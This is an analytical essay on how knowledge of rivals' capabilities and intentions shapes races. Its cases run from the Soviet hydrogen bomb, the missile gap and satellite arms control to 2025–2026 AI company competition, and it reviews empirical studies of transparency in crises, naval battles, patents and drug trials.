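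Fuchs had told the Soviets about the early American designs, which did not work. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, pointed out in 1952 that anyone who followed them would fail as the Americans had. Goncharov's research largely supports him. The Soviets spent years on a version of the faulty design and abandoned it only in early 1954. Fuchs had also passed on an idea that later proved essential, but neither side understood its importance at the time. The Soviets had accurate information about the American work, but it misled them because the American designs were flawed.

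American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, not prevented it. American work first drew Soviet attention to the weapon, and Holloway finds that Truman's decision and the later American tests made the Soviets pursue it more urgently. But an article in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Stalin or his scientists ever hesitated.

### Bombers and missiles that were not there

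In the mid-1950s, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers within a few years, and Congress voted extra money for American bombers. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than expected. The Soviets never built a large fleet. An American estimate from October 1972, published by The Black Vault, still put the fleet at only 195 heavy bombers and tankers.

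By then the Americans were more worried about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In 1957 the Soviets tested an ICBM and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans knew that the rocket worked, but not how many the Soviets had deployed. U-2 spy planes covered only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

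The American services could not agree. The CIA memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the forecasts made in 1960, and the declassified September 1961 intelligence estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) gives the later figures.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
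|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

As late as June 1961, the official figure for that summer had been 50 to 100. It changed mostly because of photography. A Corona satellite first returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. They had identified ICBM bases for the first time and found that many suspected sites were empty.

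Even the new estimate was too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number at four Soviet missiles, against 40 American ones. They say the United States learned this in 1961, but in September of that year analysts still thought the Soviets had at least ten launchers.

In their earlier forecasts, analysts had misjudged Soviet plans more than Soviet engineering. They had assumed that a country with a working missile would deploy it steadily, according to an internal document published by the Office of the Historian. The Soviet rocket was reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The analysts now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and speed up work on a better model.

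### Why the build-up continued

The United States went from 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 later in the decade, so nearly all of the build-up came after it learned the Soviets' true strength from a revised estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing their strength, but the American build-up makes this doubtful.

American leaders already had good reason to doubt the missile gap. In February 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no sign of one. Seven weeks later President Kennedy, who had warned of the gap during his campaign, asked Congress for money to speed up missile production anyway. He wanted forces that could survive a surprise attack, a goal that did not depend on the Soviets being ahead.

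The new estimate was also less reassuring than its headline figure. Analysts still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and that from about 1963 they could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year. The analysts were more confident than before that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. A missile force takes years to build, so McNamara had to plan against the force the Soviets might have later, which satellites could not photograph. He also faced pressure from the generals. According to Gresham, the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built.

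In 1967 McNamara said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He had an interest in blaming poor information for his own decisions. But if he was right, he lacked knowledge of Soviet intentions, which an accurate count of Soviet missiles in 1961 could not provide.

The Kennedy administration then made the Soviet weakness public. On 21 October 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used. Khrushchev already knew the state of his own missiles, but he and everyone he had been trying to impress now learned that the Americans had seen through his bluff.

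The following year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. The Soviets had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba but not from the Soviet Union. Sending some there was a quick way to make up for the lack of ICBMs, and the speech may have made doing so seem more urgent. However, Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians disagree about which motive mattered more.

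The speech probably had less to do with the longer Soviet build-up, because work on the better missile had begun three years earlier. American analysts now made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet build-up. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. The United States had stopped adding to its own in 1967, and the low forecasts may have made that decision easier.

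### Emery-Xu's four cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as one of four historical illustrations of their model. They sort the cases by how large the gap with a capable leader was and whether it was public:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

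All four match the model's predictions, but the history fits less well.

In the missile race, the Americans thought they were far behind when they were ahead, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues does not cover false beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues also measure the danger by the number of missiles, whereas risk in their model means cutting corners on safety. The clearest example of cutting corners came from the Soviet Union, which really was behind. In October 1960 Soviet engineers were rushing to test their second ICBM, and repaired it while it stood fuelled on the launch pad. It exploded and killed dozens of people. The Soviet leadership knew how few missiles it had, but this did not make it careful. It behaved more like the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which gambles because it still hopes to win.

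The space race also began with a false belief, but this time the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress. They learned of their error when Sputnik was launched, then hurried, as the model predicts for a small gap, and had their own satellite in orbit within four months. Although the launch was an accurate public demonstration of what the Soviets could do in space, it also helped persuade the Americans, wrongly, that they were far behind in missiles. As evidence of danger, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, long after the race to the Moon. The deaths of three astronauts and a cosmonaut in 1967, when both countries were hurrying to get there, are better evidence. However, those accidents killed the racers' own crews, while the disaster in the model harms everyone.

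**South Africa** had no nuclear rival at a similar level. Its neighbours had no nuclear weapons programmes, and the superpowers had thousands of weapons. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call its first weapon thermonuclear, but all six of its bombs were simpler fission weapons.) Secrecy may have spared South Africa a stronger international response, but in 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and under pressure from several governments South Africa called off the test but continued its weapons programme.

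Argentina and Brazil are poor evidence that, under the **Non-Proliferation Treaty**, states far behind do not race when the gap is public, though Emery-Xu and colleagues give them as examples. Each country worried mainly about the other, and neither was ever trying to catch up with the United States. The two were roughly level, which should have made openness dangerous, but they opened their nuclear sites to each other and in 1991 set up a joint agency to inspect them. The inspectors checked whether either side was diverting material to weapons, and this information about conduct helped both sides hold back.

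### Counting from space

Satellites eventually made it possible to limit missiles by treaty. In 1961, American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force ranged from "a few" to 125. By 1972, analysts could put the number of launchers at 1,527. A silo takes many months to build and is visible from orbit, so neither superpower could secretly add enough to matter.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of ICBM launchers for five years and to cap their submarine launchers. Each would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors, and both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide launchers. Neither had to admit inspectors, so they avoided the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn too much. A separate treaty limited missile defences, which satellites could also monitor.

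The freeze limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not bombers or warheads. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, and a photograph of a closed silo could not show how many warheads its missile carried. Over the rest of the decade the number of launchers changed little while the number of warheads rose by thousands. The next agreement, in 1979, dealt with this by counting every missile as carrying the largest number of warheads ever tested on its type.

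## The race in artificial intelligence, 2025 to 2026

Once a company releases an AI model, its competitors can find out how good it is by using it. The leading companies therefore get regular, fairly accurate information about each other's capabilities. Several times since the start of 2025, one of them has done something new soon after getting such information.

| News | What followed | Time between |
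|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its model R1 (20 January 2025) | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5-Max | 9 days |
| | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 11 days |
| Google releases Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | about 3 weeks |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | OpenAI widens access to its cybersecurity models | 7 days |
| OpenAI hears a rumour of a breakthrough in mathematics (1 September 2026) | OpenAI starts work on the same kind of problem | about a day |

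The speed of these responses is a reason to doubt that the news caused them. Training a large model usually takes months, so a company that releases one within three weeks of a rival had probably almost finished it before the news, which at most changed the release date.

Some releases that look like responses to a rival would have happened anyway. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each releases something notable every two months on average, at random times. Even if none of them is paying attention to the company, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will release something notable in the ten days after any given announcement. Journalists also seldom report that a company read about a rival and carried on as before. To show that news changed the pace, we need to know what the company had planned to do without it.

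### DeepSeek's cheap model

R1 alarmed American companies because DeepSeek said its models could match theirs at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. This suggests that the news sped OpenAI up, though Altman added that the company would mostly continue with its existing research plans, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*.

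OpenAI's next model was o3-mini, and OpenAI (2025) dated its safety report 31 January. Before the alarm over DeepSeek, Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* had already reported that the company planned to launch o3-mini by the end of January, so the model came out on time. Altman may have brought other releases forward, but he did not say which.

The evidence is a little better for Alibaba. It released Qwen 2.5-Max on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are at home with their families. Reuters' *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3* (2025) described the unusual timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. A company in no hurry would probably have chosen another day, though Alibaba must have done most of the work on the model earlier.

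The heads of Microsoft and Meta defended their AI budgets within days of the DeepSeek shock, as described in The Irish Times' *Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025). DeepSeek's low costs might also have persuaded American companies to spend less, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that heavy investment would be "a strategic advantage over time". This wasn't an acceleration either. MarketBeat's *Microsoft and Meta's AI Investment Plans Are Full Steam Ahead* notes that Meta had announced its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion a few days before the shock and repeated the figure afterwards.

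### Code red

On 1 December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when OpenAI released ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025). Altman delayed several projects, reportedly including advertising, to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the code red memo.

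OpenAI therefore did not build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it may still have released the model early. Press reports in early December said that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in the month, and *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions reports that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. Simo also had a reason to deny any rush, since OpenAI faced several lawsuits over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused.

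The effect on OpenAI's priorities is much clearer, because Simo said the code red had moved resources to ChatGPT. News that a rival had caught up sped up one project and slowed others. None of this shows that OpenAI took fewer precautions, which the models of technology races predict when a gap closes. Simo said the new model was safer than its predecessors on almost every measure.

### Anthropic's warning

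On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, and gave more than 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first.

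Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. On 14 April OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most trusted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called this "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", but admitted that he had missed the programme's start in February.

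In the earlier announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI had already invited security teams to apply for "even more cyber capable or permissive models". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic and presents the expansion as the next step in years of work, but a company would probably describe an expansion that way whether or not a rival had hurried it. Ding concludes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule cannot be determined from the public record. Even if it did, giving defenders more access is different from speeding up research.

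Altman later called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". If he meant it, he had little reason to think OpenAI was far behind. Axios also reported that researchers at Aisle, a security company, had found that widely available models could already spot some of the same flaws.

The announcement seems to have had more effect in China, though the evidence is thin. In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. In August, Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) said that ByteDance was reportedly building one. Both companies had been trying to catch up with the leading American models before Mythos existed, so the announcement may have given them a new target without changing their pace.

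Officials in Washington were struck more by the danger of Mythos than by the achievement. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, fear of what Mythos could do led the White House to set up what amounts to a pre-release approval system. The announcement that spurred competitors on therefore also gave a government a reason to slow them down.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The clearest case of news changing a company's pace comes from OpenAI's own account. On 1 September 2026, its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says they were "inspired by these rumors" to try a new internal model on every remaining open problem on the list.

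Nearly 100 AI agents first answered an easier question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how ordinary fluids flow. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit.

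OpenAI said it also started because the new model had suddenly become much better at mathematics. It had been training the model since 28 August and would presumably have tried it on hard problems before long even without the rumour. The rumour probably determined when it did so and how many problems it tried.

The rumour was also exaggerated. It came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had solved a version of the easier question, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI discovered this only after it had finished its own proof and contacted them to suggest a joint announcement. As with the American forecasts of Soviet missiles, a false belief about a rival's progress had prompted OpenAI's effort.

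But Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI had heard about the method as well as the result, and used the method to complete its proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that the two proofs differ significantly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how the dispute could damage scientists' trust in AI companies. Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing about the work. If it had also learned the method, that would have helped it catch up, as Klaus Fuchs's reports helped the Soviets.

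Running thousands of agents on an unfinished model might endanger people, although a hasty proof does not. OpenAI says it used the same monitoring and isolation as in its other tests. Nobody outside the company has shown whether the hurry affected its precautions.

### A lead to defend or to spend

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more care when it knows it is far ahead. The size of American AI companies' lead over Chinese ones therefore matters, but estimates of it vary widely. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and test them.

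Early in 2026 Tang Jie said that the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening", as quoted by Egypt Independent. By June he expected China to match Mythos within about eight months of its announcement. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to DW, rivalled Claude Fable 5 on important tests. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June. ChinaTalk thought Kimi K3 was getting close to Mythos but had not matched it. The lead could look like a month or most of a year, depending on which models people compared. In December the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

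American leaders have mostly treated their lead in AI as something to defend. Anthropic argued in its Mythos announcement that the new dangers were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's boast that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" and Zuckerberg's call for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

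Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as fixed, so a team in their model can use its lead to work more slowly and safely without becoming less capable the next year. Their model leaves out the possibility that a company expects to lose its lead if it slows down. Such a company has less of a lead to use for safety.

News that the gap had narrowed led US officials to try to slow China down. After Kimi K3 appeared, Trump threatened restrictions on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions against developers found to have stolen intellectual property, because Washington suspected Chinese companies of training their models on American ones. China's commerce ministry replied that it would take "all necessary measures", The Next Web reported.

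Rendall and colleagues argue for slowing down on different grounds. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States has time to work on safety and should avoid provoking a race. Counting the months between models can't confirm this claim about China's intentions, because a country that is eight months behind might be trying as hard as it can.

### Offers to slow down

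On 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, discussed the future of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports that Amodei thought AI could match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade.

According to *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, Hassabis said he would prefer "a slightly slower pace", but that this would take some coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. In remarks quoted by The AI Daily Brief, he said he could not simply slow down to it because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace".

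Both men needed to know that their rivals would slow down too, which is information about conduct. Neither asked for better information about what those rivals could build. Their offers are also hard to judge, because they gave up nothing by making them, and a false dove in Baliga and Sjöström's model would have made the same offers.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The request addressed the obstacle Hassabis had described, since no company can bring about coordination with its competitors on its own. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

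In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit government evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei still opposed a general pause. That wait would be shorter than a lead of eight months but two to three times as long as a lead of one month.

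According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Large companies could afford evaluations more easily than small ones, but a company can benefit from a rule and also be right that it reduces danger. A better test of Amodei's sincerity would be whether Anthropic accepted limits that went against its own interests while its competitors also accepted such limits.

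Talk of restraint has not visibly slowed the leading companies so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and within about a week Epoch AI, a research group, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. Amodei and Hassabis had implied this would happen. They had offered to slow down if others did, but nobody had yet given them a way to check whether others were slowing down.

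### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments had begun to discuss AI by then, partly because Mythos had worried them both. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reported that Chinese officials feared the United States could use such models against China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

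An incident channel could help even rivals that do not trust each other, because it could clear up the kind of hidden mistake that starts lasting conflicts in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network by accident, a channel would let its government explain before the other side retaliated. To make the explanation believable, the government may have to reveal something about the agent.

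Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

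Without a text, each government may have a different idea of what the other has promised. Neither has announced a limit on AI development or a way to verify compliance with one, so the talks have not yet met the condition that Hassabis and Amodei set at Davos.

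## Comparisons across many disputes and many firms

The history of a single race cannot show what would have happened without the information. Researchers partly address this by comparing many crises, or many firms, in which rivals knew more or less about each other. The comparison is fair only if the well-informed cases are otherwise similar to the rest. They seldom are, because states and firms usually choose how much to reveal.

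Suppose openness has no effect on whether a state starts a war. Of 100 peaceful states, 80 are open, and of 100 aggressive ones, only 20 are. Each year 5 percent of the peaceful states and 20 percent of the aggressive ones start a war. Then 8 percent of the open states start a war, compared with 17 percent of the secretive ones, so openness appears to halve the risk only because peaceful states are more likely to be open.

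### Seven crises and five peacekeeping efforts

In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four led to war. Finel and Lord found that openness often made the crisis worse, though it should have helped in these cases if it calms rivals who misread each other. Its effect before the First World War was unclear, and in one crisis a lack of openness seems to have let tensions ease.

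In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics in the press. Reporters emphasised the most belligerent statements and the public's divisions, and Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. There was so much coverage that he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898, when Britain and France both claimed territory on the Upper Nile, newspapers in each country played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. The two governments kept talking in secret, and France eventually backed down.

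The newspapers may have quoted every politician correctly and still misled their readers, because the loudest statements were not government policy. These two cases are therefore evidence about noisy news of intentions, and provide little evidence about accurate knowledge of intentions or weapons. A bigger weakness is that the sample contains only crises, so it leaves out any dispute that openness settled before it became a crisis.

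In *The Perils and Promise of Global Transparency* (2006), Lord argues that facts about military strength can expose a weak state's vulnerability and encourage a strong one to attack, according to Aftergood's *The Limits of Transparency* (2006). But neither of Lord's case studies, the Rwandan genocide and Singapore's information policy, is an arms race between states. She also considers transparency good for international politics on balance, though not an easy route to peace.

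*The Perils of Global Transparency* (Lindley 2007), a review of the book, calls it the most pointed attack on the usual view that openness calms arms races. Dan Lindley's own book of that year, *Promoting Peace with Information*, is more favourable to openness, but not uniformly. It covers the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage disputes after the Napoleonic Wars, and UN missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Lindley found that monitors in buffer zones had surprising difficulty making the two sides better informed. Missions helping to rebuild a country did better because they used information to refute dangerous rumours.

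A peacekeeper who refutes a rumour addresses a specific fear, whereas a free press may only make that fear worse. However, UN missions usually arrive after the fighting has stopped and the parties have agreed to let them in, so these rivals may be easier to reassure than most.

### Watching from orbit

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) used records of military disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Serious disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they explain that satellites make surprise attacks harder, which makes it harder for most countries to invade successfully. The helpful information is mostly about conduct, such as whether an army is massing at the border.

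That explanation works for the target's satellites but not for the attacker's, which don't help the target see an attack coming. The attacker's satellites might instead deter it by revealing that the target is stronger than expected. But satellite owners may also have fewer serious disputes for other reasons. Setopati notes that the number of governments with their own reconnaissance satellites is still limited. The first three, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons, which gave their rivals another reason to be careful.

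In an article for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke pointed out that Russia could not invade a larger part of Ukraine covertly, the way it had begun its 2014 invasion. Satellites photographed Russian troops gathering in the winter of 2021–22, and Russia invaded anyway. One exception does not refute a statistical pattern, but it illustrates that visibility deters only attackers who need surprise.

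### Secret allies

If mutual optimism causes wars, secret alliances should make war more likely, because a state that does not know about its rival's ally will overestimate its own chances. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested this in 2016 and found that secret alliances were associated with war. Lindsey's *Essays on Information and Conflict* (2016) cites a similar finding by Lai (2004), that crises were more likely to end in war if states mobilised secretly.

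Lindsey objects that a state already planning to attack has good reason to hide its allies and its mobilisation, so its hostile plans could explain both the secrecy and the war. A secret ally could also make its partner overconfident, and these tests cannot distinguish that overconfidence from a rival's reasonable ignorance.

Other researchers have used the balance of forces to measure how uncertain states are, with conflicting results. Reed found in 2003 that war was more likely between states of equal strength, which he took to be the most uncertain about who would win. But Bas and Schub found in 2014, using a measure based on the global balance of power, that more uncertainty went with less conflict. Neither measure captures optimism, because two states can be equally strong and know it, and a state that is unsure of its chances may become cautious, like the poorly informed state in Balsgaard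 and Jensen's model that makes only a small demand.

### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey found a way to test mutual optimism without measuring anyone's beliefs. In the age of sail, an admiral who did not want to fight could usually try to sail away, and gave up nothing valuable by leaving. If both sides could see that fleet A had more guns than fleet B, B would stay only if it knew of some advantage that the guns did not show, such as better crews. The number of guns should therefore predict the winner when one side was forced to fight, because it was protecting a convoy, trapped against the shore, under orders to fight or caught while fleeing, but not when both fleets chose to fight.

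The sample is 92 battles that the British navy fought between 1650 and 1833, with at least four ships on each side. Lindsey measured strength by guns, or by ships where there was no record of the guns. His estimates imply the following losses:

| | Battles | Share of enemy ships taken or sunk by a fleet with 40% of the strength | By a fleet with 60% of the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one side could not avoid the battle | 58 | 8% | 38% |
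| Both sides chose to fight | 34 | 2% | 5% |

As predicted, visible strength mattered much less when both sides had chosen to fight. Admirals also seem to have judged their chances well. When only one side could choose whether to fight, it took or sank an average of 45 percent of the other's ships. In 1690 the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, and his officers unanimously advised him to retreat. The Queen ordered him to fight, and he was badly defeated.

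The table also shows that few ships were lost in the battles that both sides chose, which weakens the test because there were few losses to predict from the fleets' guns. Each of two equal fleets would lose about 3 or 4 percent of its ships in a battle that both sides chose and 23 percent in the others. When Lindsey used historians' verdicts on who had won, or the raw number of ships lost, the difference between the two kinds of battle was not statistically significant.

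Even if the test is sound, better information would have prevented only some of these battles. If both admirals had been fully informed, the weaker would probably have tried to escape in many of the 34 battles that both chose. In most of the other 58, the side that wanted to fight was right to expect to win. Accurate information might also have caused some new battles, since an admiral who learned that a passing fleet was weak would have had reason to chase it. Lord describes the same danger, although a weak state, unlike a fleet, cannot sail away and may have to make concessions instead.

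### Laws that made firms publish

Governments can order firms, but not rival governments, to disclose their secrets. When a law changes what firms must publish, researchers can study the effect of disclosure without relying on firms that chose to disclose.

In 1999 the US Congress passed a law that made most patent applications public 18 months after filing. Previously, they had stayed secret until the patent was granted. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not affect. They estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

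After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Very similar patents came to overlap less, while distant but related ones overlapped more, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Inventors therefore seem to have avoided repeating each other's work and moved into neighbouring areas instead. Disclosure did not put firms off research. In their working paper, Hegde and colleagues found that firms in line for a larger change, because their patents had taken longer to be granted, raised their research spending by 4 percent. (That figure is for a difference of one standard deviation in the delay.)

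These results are least informative about the inventors who most wanted secrecy, because applicants who sought no foreign patent could opt out of early publication. A patent also gives its owner exclusive rights, so rivals that read it have to find a way around the invention, whereas they may simply copy an unprotected discovery that a racer reveals.

A rule on drug trials seems to have had a different effect. From 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required companies to report more of their results and to report them promptly. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared trials before and after the rule. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, and Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works.

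| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful Phase 2 trials whose results were reported | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials whose results were reported | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | nearly 70% | below 50% |

Cunningham and colleagues think firms slowed down to learn from their rivals' results before spending more of their own money. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for this, as they acknowledge, because costs or methods might have changed around the same time. Stronger evidence is that firms were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but their results had not yet been reported, and that this was true only from 2017 onwards.

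What a rival's result did to other firms depended on what it taught them. The next table shows how the chance of starting a Phase 2 trial changed after one standard deviation more successes or failures elsewhere:

| | More successes | More failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that work in a similar way | +1.65 percentage points | −1.17 points |
| Competing drugs in the same therapeutic class | −1.08 points | +1.86 points |

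A success drew in firms that could use the same idea and deterred firms for which it meant only more competition. A single announcement can therefore speed up one rival and slow down another, although the effects are small.

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025) also studied mandatory trial reporting in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*. According to a summary by NEOMA Business School, patients got safer drugs but fewer of them, because some companies cut back their trials. The summary puts the loss at 7.6 million years of healthy life, compared with what would have happened if those companies had kept up with their peers. The true loss would be lower if the companies that cut back mostly dropped their least promising trials.

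Waiting makes sense for a drug company that can learn from a rival's failure and still sell its own product later. In a technology race where the winner takes nearly everything, a competitor that waits may have nothing left to win. The drug studies are therefore poor evidence that disclosure would slow such a race.

Disclosure may even speed up progress in competitions to solve a technical problem. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares contests that are open from the start with contests that begin with a period of secrecy. Entrants who cannot see the best solution so far must either refine their own, which is usually worse, or attempt a larger leap. Openness lets everyone build on the best solution, and the paper concludes that this can lead to faster improvement. Comparing the secret and open periods within a single contest is less convincing, because the secret period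 always comes first and entrants may work differently near the end.

### Firms that choose what to reveal

Most news about a rival comes from disclosures that it chose to make. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) examines how drug companies respond when a competitor announces an early trial in the same therapeutic area. The companies invested less if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak, as models of discouragement and pursuit predict. Because these announcements were voluntary, a law that forced every company to announce its trials might not have the same effect.

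Companies may announce the trials most likely to scare off rivals, as firms do with milestones in the model by Shao, Wu and Zhang. If so, researchers mostly see the trials that deter rivals, and studying those would make disclosure look more effective at slowing rivals than it would be if firms had to reveal everything.

Two studies provide direct evidence that competition changes what firms reveal. Kao (2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13 percent less likely to report its own trial results. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, studied a 2011 law that gave US patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. The law put slow filers at a disadvantage, and firms that lagged in the race to file strategically changed their disclosures in response.

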